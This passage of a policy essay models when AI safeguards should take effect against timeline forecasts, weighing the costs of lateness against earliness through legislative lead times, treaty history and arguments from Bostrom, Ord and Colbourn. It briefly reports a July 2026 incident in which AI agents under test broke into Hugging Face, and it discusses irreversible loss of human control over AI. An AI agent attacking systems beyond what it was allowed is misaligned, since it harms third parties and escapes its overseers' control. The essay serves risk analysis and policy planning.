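The hazards follow from Kokotajlo's quantiles and the Forethought essay's split by presidential term, if each percentage applies to the end of its year. The chance that TED-AI has not arrived is 90% at the end of 2027 and 73% at the end of 2028, so the hazard for 2028 is 17/90, or about 19%. That chance falls to 50% by the end of 2030, a factor of 0.68 over two years or 0.83 a year, so the hazard for 2029 and 2030 is about 17% a year.

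| Period | Not yet arrived, start of period | Not yet arrived, end of period | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 100% | 90% | about 5% |
| 2028 | 90% | 73% | about 19% |
| 2029–30 | 73% | 50% | about 17% |
| 2031–32 | 50% | 37% | about 14% |
| 2033–36 | 37% | 24% | about 10% |
| 2037–50 | 24% | at least 10% | at most about 6% |

The hazard averages at most about 8% a year from 2031 to 2050. It falls because, if TED-AI hasn't arrived by 2037, some obstacle has probably turned out to be serious.

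With a fixed loss, no single quantile is right for everyone. If K = 10E, the threshold is a hazard of 10% a year. The hazard in Kokotajlo's forecast passes it at the start of 2028, so the target date is the end of 2027, his tenth percentile. Ord's forecast implies a hazard of about 3% a year until 2029, 6% for the next two years and 6 or 7% from then until 2038, after which it averages less than 2%. At least on these averages, it never reaches the threshold, so a planner with the same K and E who used Ord's forecast would keep postponing the safeguard and never build it.

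### Why the hazard condition is not enough

A hazard that rises and then falls crosses the threshold twice. In Kokotajlo's forecast with K = 10E, it does so at the start of 2028 and again around the end of 2036. Expected cost has a local minimum at the first date, because the hazard is about to become too high to justify waiting. It has a local maximum at the second, because a planner who finishes the safeguard then has already run most of the risk and will still bear early costs through years when arrival is fairly unlikely. After the second date, expected cost falls again the longer the safeguard is postponed, and is lower still if it is never built.

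Arrow and colleagues found the same pattern in the shop's problem. Two stock levels satisfy their condition, but only one is a good choice, and the manager also has to check whether holding no stock would be cheaper. Similarly, a planner setting a deadline has to compare the total cost of each candidate date with the cost of never acting. The next table does this for three sizes of fixed loss, using the cost of being one year early as the unit. It assumes that Kokotajlo's probability reaches 90% at the end of 2050 and ignores costs after that.

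| Safeguard works from | K = 6E | K = 10E | K = 20E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| End of 2027 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| End of 2028 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| End of 2030 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| End of 2036 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| Never | 5.4 | 9.0 | 18.0 |

When K is 10E, the end of 2027 is the best choice. When K is 6E, the end of 2027 still beats the dates on either side of it, but doing nothing is better still. Doing nothing stops being the best choice when K reaches about 8E. When K is 20E, the planner should have the safeguard as soon as possible. If K is hundreds of times E, as it might be for a catastrophe, the planner shouldn't wait even if the hazard is only 1% a year.

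No value of K in this model makes the median the best date. As K grows, the best date jumps from "never" to the end of 2027 and then moves earlier. A planner who thinks that being late is a single irreversible loss, and who accepts something like Kokotajlo's January forecast, therefore has no reason to choose 2030 as a compromise.

The option of never acting depends on two assumptions that are probably too strong. One is that an idle safeguard costs as much in its twentieth year as in its first. The other is that nothing gets worse after the initial loss. Most real cases combine a fixed loss with a cost for each further year, and then the condition is

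K × hazard rate + L × F(d) / (1 − F(d)) = E

A moderate fixed loss can move a deadline from the median to the tenth percentile. Suppose L = E and K = 6E. The yearly cost alone would put the target at the median, the end of 2030, and the fixed loss alone would favour never acting. Together they put the target at the tenth percentile, the end of 2027, because the fixed loss makes it too risky to wait through the high-hazard years and the yearly cost rules out never acting.

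So we also can't tell from a tenth-percentile deadline why somebody chose it. They may think that each late year is nine times as bad as an early one, or that being late, however short the delay, is as bad as being between eight and twenty years early.

### What the model leaves out

**The target date should be later if rushing makes a safeguard less effective.** In the model, a testing regime finished in 2027 is as good as one finished in 2030. Suppose instead that quality can improve with time, and the planner only wants to maximise the chance that a safeguard is both on time and effective. Moving the date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028 cuts the chance of being on time from 90% to 73%, so the extra year must raise the chance that the safeguard works by at least 23% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 62%. From 2033 to 2036 the hazard is lower, so an improvement of about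 11% a year would be enough. The argument for waiting is weaker if regulators can release a rough version and fix it later.

**Lead times are uncertain.** A planner can choose when to start a safeguard, but not exactly when it will work. Suppose a safeguard that should take three years is equally likely to take two or four. In the running example, keeping the chance of lateness at 10% then means moving the planned completion date from the end of 2027 to about June 2027. Uncertainty about the lead time moves the planned date earlier when lateness is much worse than earliness. When the two are equally bad, it moves the date about three months later, because Kokotajlo's probability rises more slowly after the median than before it.

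**Safeguards can be partial.** Suppose the cost ratio for a complete licensing system is 3, which gives a target of late 2028. Suppose also that a simple duty to report large training runs would prevent half the harm at a fifth of the yearly cost. The duty's cost ratio is then 7.5, so it should be in force by about February 2028. The rest of the licensing system prevents the other half of the harm at four fifths of the cost, so its ratio is just under 2 and its target date slips to about September 2029. The basic case for a schedule with several dates is that it allows the reporting duty to start earlier than the rest of the system.

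Some changes in costs over time don't affect which quantile is best. Gneiting proves that the best quantile stays the same if the planner stretches or compresses the calendar, as long as lateness and earliness are measured on the same adjusted calendar. For example, a planner who measures both in units of AI progress instead of years gets the same quantile.

The target does change if mistakes cost more when arrival is early. By Gneiting's result, the planner should then multiply each date's probability by its importance, rescale the total to 100% and read off the usual quantile. In the running example, counting arrivals up to the end of 2030 as twice as important as later ones moves the equal-cost target from the end of 2030 to late 2029. Whether early arrival is more dangerous is a separate dispute.

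The cost of being early may also fade as companies get used to a rule. If an idle safeguard costs nothing after its first five years, the equal-cost target moves to about August 2029. But a rule written for today's systems may become more of a nuisance as it ages, which is a reason to set a later date. In the extreme case where costs grow with the square of the error, the best date is no longer a quantile, and the possibility of arrival a century from now can make it much later.

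**Policy can change the arrival date**, whereas a newsvendor's order doesn't change how many people want a newspaper. A safeguard that slows development, such as a limit on training runs, provides extra time only if it takes effect before AI arrives. Missing that chance is a one-off loss, so it adds to K and moves the target date earlier. Announcing a deadline might also encourage developers to finish their most ambitious training runs before it takes effect. That would raise the hazard just before the target date, which is a reason to set an earlier date or give less notice.

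If a slowdown already has firm backing, the deadlines for every other safeguard can be later, because the slowdown moves the whole timeline distribution later. But planners should be careful about counting on one. If each ministry postpones its deadline because it expects somebody else to slow AI down, and nobody does, all of them will be late.

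## How costly is it to act too late, and how costly to act too early?

Nobody has measured what it costs for any AI safeguard to come a year too late or a year too early. Partial evidence comes from how long past laws have taken, economic models of delay, and research on false alarms. This evidence is often enough to tell which cost is larger for a given safeguard, but rarely by how much.

### Which harms can be repaired afterwards?

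If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses people loans, a court can order the bank to compensate them. If a rule against such systems comes late, the harm grows each year, but only until the rule takes effect.

Other harms are permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, and a later ban on publication doesn't get the copies back. A ban doesn't recover stolen weights either. The economist Li Gan models the worst case, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, in the November 2026 working paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

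Many harms fall in between. In a worked example in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume, rather than estimate, that half of the industries using a new technology could not give it up after a disaster. They suggest that schools might be unable to withdraw language models even once it was clear that the models harmed learning.

Gan separates two sources of danger, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accrues every month. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. A late safeguard can still reduce the remaining state hazard, so the loss grows with each month of delay, like the yearly loss L in the previous section. But it can't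 undo a step that a developer has already taken, so for step hazard the loss is closer to the fixed loss K.

Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which the chance of losing control is 75% over an 18-month period of very fast progress. If that danger were spread evenly over the period, a safeguard that started working after six months would have a 37% chance of coming too late, and one that started after a year would have a 60% chance. In Gan's model the danger rises with capability, so the chance of losing control in the early months would be lower and delay would matter most near the end. The 75% is also one group's judgement, and someone who put it at 5% would calculate much less harm from delay using the same model.

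### Does influence shrink or grow as AI approaches?

Delay can do harm even before the dangerous capability exists, as Kokotajlo argued in 2020 when he described a "point of no return." He writes that if AI profits make the opposition to a slowdown too strong, people will wish they had built a political movement earlier. If he is right, a law becomes politically harder to pass every year, and a government that waits may get no safeguard at all rather than a late one.

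Ord expects the opposite in at least one case. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views, he thinks the US and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the danger visible. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but closer to superintelligence they would only need to look at what existing systems can do.

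Both could be right, since voters may become more worried while the industry becomes richer. Ord's argument seems stronger for treaties, which need several governments to believe in the danger, and weaker for rules that one industry can lobby against. His argument also depends on gradual progress. According to the same summary, if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the first laboratory to achieve this could get many effective years ahead of its rivals, which would increase the pressure to race. Visible warning signs might then come too late to act on.

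### How long do laws and treaties take?

Even a government convinced of the danger needs time to act. The lead times below start when a law is formally proposed or a treaty opens for signature.

| Measure | Start | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, on the largest AI models | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 10 months |
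| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | not yet in force | over 30 years |

The treaty figures leave out the negotiations, which took more than a decade for chemical weapons. Lead times can also grow after a law has passed. The EU's high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that summer, and some will not apply until August 2028. Average lead times also tend to be too short, because they exclude laws that never passed.

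A safeguard begun in January 2026 would be working by November 2027 at New York's pace and by August 2032 at the pace of the EU's high-risk duties. In Kokotajlo's January forecast, the chance that TED-AI arrives before the safeguard is just under 10% at New York's pace and about 60% at the EU's. A legislature that takes as long as the EU is therefore targeting a date later than his median.

Governments can move faster after a shock. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's incident report and coverage by Fortune, Axios, the Associated Press and Reuters give the following dates:

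- **11–13 July:** the agents carry out the attack.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and two outside organisations publish their reports.
- **By 11 September:** Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI.
- **29 September:** President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.
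- **30 September:** an official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry.

Axios reported that the commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the investigation was probably not a response to the attack. The accord came eleven weeks after the attack and has no legal force. Other incidents that summer may also have contributed to it. So a visible incident can lead to a promise within months, but a binding rule probably takes longer. OpenAI took a week to discover that the agents were its own, which would be far too long if the harm were irreversible.

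In the Forethought essay, Ord warns against waiting for this kind of clarity. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the most "knee-jerk" responses will be possible. He also warns ministers against treating the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever timeline they prefer. He compares such ministers to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

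### What do early rules get wrong?

The argument for waiting is that lawmakers will know more later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology's course cheaply while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Under this trade-off, now called *Collingridge's dilemma*, early rules are easier to adopt and amend but less well informed.

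The EU AI Act shows how quickly an early rule can become outdated. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no special provisions for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. In December 2023 they agreed that a general-purpose model would be presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Only one or two models were thought to exceed that threshold at the time. The duties took effect 20 months later, in August 2025. Gan cites an estimate that training compute doubles about every six months, which means it grows about tenfold in 20 months. A model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute in 2023 could therefore have a successor that was no closer to the frontier but exceeded the threshold by the time the duties applied.

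In a second case, the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, under a rule based partly on how fast the chips could exchange data. By November, only about a month later, Nvidia was offering a version for China with slower connections but otherwise similar performance. The US government dropped the data-speed criterion a year later.

Both mistakes were correctable. The EU gave the Commission power to change its threshold without a new act, and the US rewrote its chip rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends *adaptive regulation*, in which regulators expect to update the rules as they learn, as the default for emerging technologies. A regulator can also choose rules that need little technical knowledge. In the model of *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), companies disagree with regulators about how far to develop a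 technology, so they have little incentive to report honestly what they have learned about it. The best guarantee against the worst case in this model is a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments.

Some consequences of an early rule are harder to reverse. Ord suggests in the Forethought essay that the chip controls may backfire if AI takes until 2035, because they will have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. He says the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines. If he is right, amending the rule later would not undo the damage, because the factories would already exist.

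### Is it better to wait while the risks are unknown?

Society can also delay adopting a technology while it learns how dangerous the technology is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner chooses when each industry should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology might cause a disaster, and each year without one makes the planner more confident that none is coming. If one comes, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some industries can't switch back.

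In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the industries using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage worth between one and five times their output.

In the industry with the least to lose, the damage would just cancel out the output. Its chance of a disaster in the first year is 20% × 5%, or 1%, and its chance of being stuck is half of that. Being stuck means losing everything the old technology would have produced from then on, which is worth 50 years of current output at the example's growth and interest rates. The expected loss from using the new technology for a year is therefore 0.5% × 50, or a quarter of a year's output. The industry should wait until the new technology is at least 25% better than the old one or the risk looks smaller. Industries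 with more to lose should wait longer.

The chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's growth advantage is 0.6 percentage points a year, but almost 60 if it is 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so there is more to lose from a mistake.

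These numbers probably exaggerate the case for delay. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first. If AI is already more than 25% better in some harmless industry, that industry should adopt it at once. The delay also applies to use, not to development. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution, but they show that a temporary ban in only the most harmful industries can be better than no regulation.

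The most important objection concerns how people learn about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the risks become clearer with time even if nobody uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology.

To illustrate his two-period model, suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30% chance of also doing harm of 4. The expected value in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a planner who considered only that period would not use it. But full use reveals whether the harm is real. If it isn't, which is 70% likely, the planner can continue and gain another 1 in the second period. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the total expected value is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.43, so using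 AI is better than not using it.

That calculation assumes the planner can stop using AI. If they can't, harmful AI does damage in both periods, and full use has an expected value of −0.38. With these numbers, the planner should not use AI even partially. Gans shows that with other numbers, a little early use can be worthwhile even when it is irreversible.

An early restriction has another disadvantage if it stops people from discovering harms that could be repaired. This seems a good argument against restricting office chatbots before anyone knows what goes wrong with them. The argument is much weaker for a system that might escape human control, because the harm people learned from would be irreversible.

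### What do delayed benefits cost?

Acting too early does much more harm when the measure slows AI down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to surgery that might kill a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. Launching then raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

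He then allows for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people continue to die. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is zero for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and over nine years for 50%. The best launch is early when safety research is either very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it.

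The eight-month figure depends heavily on a simplifying assumption of a constant death rate with a life expectancy of 40 years, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. With that death rate in the same model, the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven years, though the true answer would be somewhat lower because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Even on Bostrom's values, then, short delays do less harm than his basic model implies.

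For people alive today, a one-year delay is about as bad as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk, or 2.5 points at Bostrom's death rate. A one-year halt to development benefits them if it reduces the risk by more than that. In the previous section's fixed-loss example, a target at the end of 2027 was better than never acting once K reached about eight times E. For the one-year halt, that ratio corresponds to cutting extinction risk by about six percentage points.

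Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and anyone who gives them much weight should accept far longer delays. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding AI up, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning his age group should gain more than most from an early launch, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom warns that his models don't by themselves imply any particular policy.

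Timing also affects how much a halt achieves. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after an AGI system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment. On this view, a halt at the tenth percentile would be a poor choice if AGI turned out to be decades away. But his approach relies on developers being able to stop at the right moment, which Kokotajlo doubts. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead.

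Gan proposes a less expensive kind of delay, in which a developer puts all its computing power into safety research before starting its original development path late. Because computing power quadruples every year in his scenario, a developer that starts a year late can reproduce its old path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

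Gan doesn't convert the lost value and the avoided risk into a common unit, but we can calculate the break-even point. Giving up 13% of the value to avoid 67 percentage points of risk is worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed about a fifth (0.13/0.67) of the value of those five years of services. A permanent loss of control would clearly exceed that. Even if the initial risk were 7.5% and the plan cut the hazard by the same factor, the loss would only need to exceed about twice the five-year value.

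Politicians may still object. Customers would lose all the value of the first two years, well before most of the benefits appeared. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would catch up in about a year if the leader's progress stopped. Most importantly, the plan fails if safety research is unproductive, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

### How much credibility does a missed date cost?

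A tenth-percentile date will usually pass without AI arriving, and people may take that as a failed prediction. Ord expects some of this after 2027. In the Forethought essay, he suggests that by 2035 people working on catastrophic risks could have lost much of their influence because their ideas seem discredited. He advises them to be less willing to say things that would look foolish if AI came late. Bostrom similarly worries that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help.

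This cost fits easily into the earlier model. Let C be the one-off loss of credibility if the target date passes before AI arrives. The planner suffers C with probability 1 − F(d), and the fixed loss K from being late with probability F(d). The expected total is

K × F(d) + C × (1 − F(d)) = C + (K − C) × F(d)

When the planner is choosing between dates, losing credibility therefore has the same effect as reducing the cost of lateness by C. When the planner is choosing whether to act at all, C itself also counts. In the previous section's example with K = 10E, a target at the end of 2027 cost 7.5E and never acting cost 9E. With a 90% chance of losing C, acting is no longer worthwhile if C is more than about 1.7 years of early costs. If K is 20E, C would have to be more than ten years of early costs before acting stopped being worthwhile.

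Nobody has measured C for AI, but researchers have studied a similar problem with US tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to estimate whether tornadoes did more harm in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. A false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. This suggests that people take warnings less seriously after false alarms, although the areas could also differ in ways the regression didn't account for.

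The survey evidence is more mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) combined four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern US with records of actual warnings. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they took protective action, and people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. However, people may not do what they say they do during a warning. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) found in another survey that people who perceived more false alarms or more missed tornadoes trusted the weather service less, so warning too late can also reduce trust.

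These results can't supply a value for C. Tornado warnings cover minutes or hours, and people in tornado country hear enough of them to learn how reliable they are. AI deadlines are years apart and are aimed at governments, which have advisers who could explain what a 10% chance means. But political opponents have a motive to publicise a missed AI date, whereas few people gain from discrediting the weather service. It is also hard to tell when an AI deadline was a false alarm. If a government delays AI and no disaster follows, critics can say there was never any danger, even if the delay prevented one. Tornado warnings don't have this problem, because they don't stop tornadoes.

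Researchers may soon be able to measure C by asking the same legislators, once before the end of 2027 and again a year later, how seriously they take AI risk. The result would be informative only if 2027 passes without a major AI event.

Lawmakers can also reduce C by presenting the deadline as a precaution rather than a prediction. A city that requires fire exits doesn't lose credibility when a building never catches fire. If AI is not yet dangerous in 2030, a law that required a laboratory to be ready by 2028 will be easier to defend than one based on a prediction that AI would be dangerous by then, particularly if the laboratory has been useful in the meantime.

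### How does the ratio differ between safeguards?

Requiring companies to report large training runs early would burden them mainly with paperwork, since they already know how much computing power they use. The reports would give regulators the information they need before writing stricter rules, which partly addresses Collingridge's dilemma. If the requirement comes late, regulators may not learn who is training dangerous systems in time to act. Early rules can be badly designed, and a reporting threshold can become outdated like any other, but the result would mostly be too many or too few reports.

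Protecting model weights from theft too late is also much worse than protecting them too early. A stolen copy can't be recovered. Restricting access early can slow down a company's own researchers, but good security is useful right away because it protects today's models too.

Detailed technical standards, however, are the rules most likely to become outdated, and if the harm they address is repairable, the only loss from a late standard is the damage done in the meantime. Governments can also expand support for people who lose their jobs to AI after the losses begin, although families may suffer badly while they wait.

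Halting AI development too early or too late would do great harm. Each year that a halt comes too early delays medical advances, deprives customers of valuable services and uses up political support, while a halt that comes too late may achieve nothing. How the two harms compare depends mainly on how much a halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how much weight future generations get, so people who disagree about those two questions will disagree about the comparison even if they agree about everything else.

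| Measure | Cost of being late | Cost of being early | Late-to-early cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Regulators don't know whom to regulate | Paperwork; the threshold may need updating | Well above 1 |
| Security for model weights | Stolen copies are irrecoverable | Spending; slower research | Well above 1 |
| Public laboratory for testing AI | Dangerous systems go untested | Staff and equipment; tests become outdated | Above 1 |
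| Temporary ban on AI in the most harmful uses | Some uses are hard to withdraw | Lost output; less learning from use | Above 1 if the harm is irreversible |
| Detailed technical standards | Repairable harm continues | Rules become outdated; compliance is wasted | Around 1 or below |
| Support for workers who lose their jobs | Hardship until support arrives | Public money spent before it is needed | Around 1 |
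| Treaty on who may train the most powerful systems | Possibly worthless once somebody has trained one | Negotiating effort; mistrust if countries cheat | Above 1 for negotiating; disputed for its limits |
| Halt to frontier development | Possibly permanent loss of control | Delayed cures and services; lost credibility | Disputed, from below 1 to far above it |

The last two rows combine measures with very different costs. Negotiating a treaty, training inspectors and giving a regulator the legal power to order a halt cost little compared with stopping development. These preparations take a long time, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows, and a government that hasn't made them can't halt development at short notice. Their ratio is therefore high even for someone who thinks a halt now would be a mistake, as long as they see a reasonable chance of wanting one later.

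## Who plans to the tenth percentile, who to the median, and why?

Most people who argue publicly for a particular date start from how bad a catastrophe would be, or from how much effort would be wasted if AI comes late. Few start from a cost ratio, but their choice of date implies one, and it isn't always the ratio their own premises support.

### Colbourn's case for the 10% date

In *AGI x-risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2022), Greg Colbourn argued that forecasters should lead with the date by which they see a 10% chance of AGI, because with the whole world at stake that date is the deadline for solving alignment. He complained that most effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) emphasised medians between 2050 and 2060. He thought a 10% chance of AGI within ten years was already "crunch time" and justified spending perhaps 100 to 1,000 times more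 on the problem.

In January 2026 Colbourn published an updated version, which moved the 10% date to the end of 2026. It called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI to be in place by then, since he didn't expect anyone to solve alignment that year. He took the date from a website that combines forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets. The site's 80% range for AGI began in 2027.

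His argument needs five premises:

1. AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the date in question.
2. AGI would automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless somebody had solved alignment.
4. The treaty has to be in force before AGI arrives, because the point of no return would follow soon after.
5. A 10% chance of being too late is the most that anyone should accept.

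The fifth premise sets the quantile. Colbourn supports it by citing the stakes and adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, he writes, humanity would be doing far more than it is about AI. He concedes in a footnote that people might instead argue endlessly about whether the chance was really 10%.

### Why 10% and not 1%?

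Extinction is a single loss, so the fixed-loss model fits better than one in which every late year does the same damage. In that second model, a tenth-percentile target would imply that a late year is nine times as bad as an early one. By the previous section's estimate, delaying superintelligence by a year is about as bad for people alive today as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. If AGI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, being late is therefore about as bad as 38 years of delay (30/0.8).

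The table assumes that a treaty would remove the risk entirely and that Kokotajlo's January forecast for TED-AI also applies to AGI.

| Chance that AGI kills everyone without a treaty | Loss from being late, in years of delay | Best date for the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 6 | Never |
| 10% | about 13 | End of 2027 |
| 30% | about 38 | At once |
| 90% | about 113 | At once |

On these assumptions, the tenth percentile is the best target only if the chance of extinction is between about 6 and 15%. Colbourn's figures are higher. In 2022 he cited a survey of people working on AI risk whose median answer was a 30% existential risk, having dropped his own guess of more than 50% when a commenter objected. By 2026 he was repeating the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. His premises therefore seem to call for a treaty at once, whatever the date of the tenth percentile.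 (With the higher death rate that Bostrom assumed, the range becomes roughly 20 to 48%, which does include the survey's 30%. Giving weight to future generations moves the date earlier again.)

Colbourn came closest to explaining why he uses 10% in the discussion of *AGI x-risk timelines*. He cited an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist, of a more than 10% chance of AGI within 14 years. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't show a 10% chance within ten years. Colbourn converted the estimate to 6 or 7% for that period and said the difference would hardly change what he did. So he seems to use 10% as a round number for a risk too large to ignore.

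The tenth percentile is a reasonable convention. The 1% date in Kokotajlo's January forecast would have been around March 2026, which is too soon to plan for, and nobody can tell a good 1% estimate from a good 3% one.

### A 10% chance of what?

The commenter fergusq objected that the tests behind the 10% don't show whether a system can do AI research. Colbourn added the second premise in response, but that premise is a separate claim, and the forecasts don't support it.

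Forecasting automated research directly, as fergusq recommended, also has problems, such as ambiguous questions. One Metaculus question is when an AI could build a programming system that can write speech-transcription software from scratch. Some forecasters think this has already happened, because a coding model can download standard data and train a standard network with a short script. Others may take "from scratch" to mean inventing a new kind of network. If so, the published date is an average of answers to two different questions.

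These ambiguities can move a deadline by years. The Metaculus medians for weakly general AI and for the first general AI system are about four years apart. A treaty timed to the weaker definition could be in force well before anyone is close to superintelligence. Colbourn would accept that, since he thinks a treaty that waits for proof of dangerous capability would come too late, but starting early makes the treaty more burdensome than his argument suggests.

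### Commenters with lower estimates

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, put the chance of AGI in 2026, and the chance of doom if it arrives, at no more than 10% each. Colbourn asked what he would do if he believed the higher figures. Abramovitch said he might go fairly crazy, which Colbourn took as a sign that he was rejecting the figures because they were frightening. Abramovitch denied this, saying his estimates came mostly from base rates and from examining current systems. He still considers AI risk one of the most important things to work on. Even if Colbourn were right about Abramovitch's motives, that wouldn't show the estimates are wrong.

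A third commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 1 in 10,000 and thought effective altruists were too willing to believe fringe views on thin evidence. Colbourn replied that the 10% came from thousands of people on forecasting platforms, not from effective altruists. That answers the charge about the number's source, but not fergusq's point about what it measures.

Doubt about whether AGI will arrive delays a tenth-percentile deadline less than one might expect. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to Kokotajlo's January forecast and a sceptic who sees almost no chance of AGI. The pooled chance reaches 10% when Kokotajlo's reaches 20%, around August 2028, seven months after his own tenth percentile. Doing the same with Ord's forecast moves the date from about 2029 to about 2031.

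Abramovitch's other estimate is a bigger problem for Colbourn. In the table, the best date for the treaty is the end of 2027 if the chance of extinction is 10%, but having no treaty is better if the chance is 5%. For someone who counts only people alive today, the case for planning to the early tail therefore depends more on how dangerous AGI is than on when it arrives.

### When the start date has already passed

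Colbourn published his second post on 5 January 2026, which left less than a year to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force. Even if governments had opened a finished text for signature that month, it would have taken effect in September 2027 at the pace of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or in April 2030 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Kokotajlo's January forecast puts the chance of TED-AI arriving by April 2030 at about 42%. Colbourn more or less accepts that his deadline was unrealistic. He wrote that it was "way past crunch time" and that moving the 10% date to 2027 would make things only slightly less urgent.

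If nobody can meet a deadline, the safeguard is overdue. To decide what to do next, planners also need to know the earliest feasible date and the chance that even that date is too late. Acting sooner still helps after the deadline has passed. In Kokotajlo's forecast, each month of delay during 2028 adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance that the treaty comes too late.

The deadline had also moved. In 2022 Colbourn thought the world had up to ten years to solve alignment, but less than four years later, in 2026, his 10% date was the end of that year. A research programme planned to run from 2022 to 2032 would have lost six years of its schedule.

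PauseAI US campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. Its leader argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts make no difference to someone promoting a strong measure, and that a measure which depends on every small update is probably too fragile. This seems right for a safeguard that is overdue on every forecast the planner takes seriously. It is less convincing for an indefinite pause, which does a lot of harm if it comes decades early. If acting too late is counted as a fixed loss equal to ten years of acting early, the best choice is to act by the end of 2027 under Kokotajlo's January forecast and never to act under Ord's. A supporter of the pause therefore has to argue that the loss from acting too late is much larger than ten early years.

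### A plan for any scenario above 10%

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave 2027 as his median date for an AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company. He understands why others have later medians, but thinks they should still consider his schedule plausible, say, more than 10% likely, and that somebody should therefore have a plan for it.

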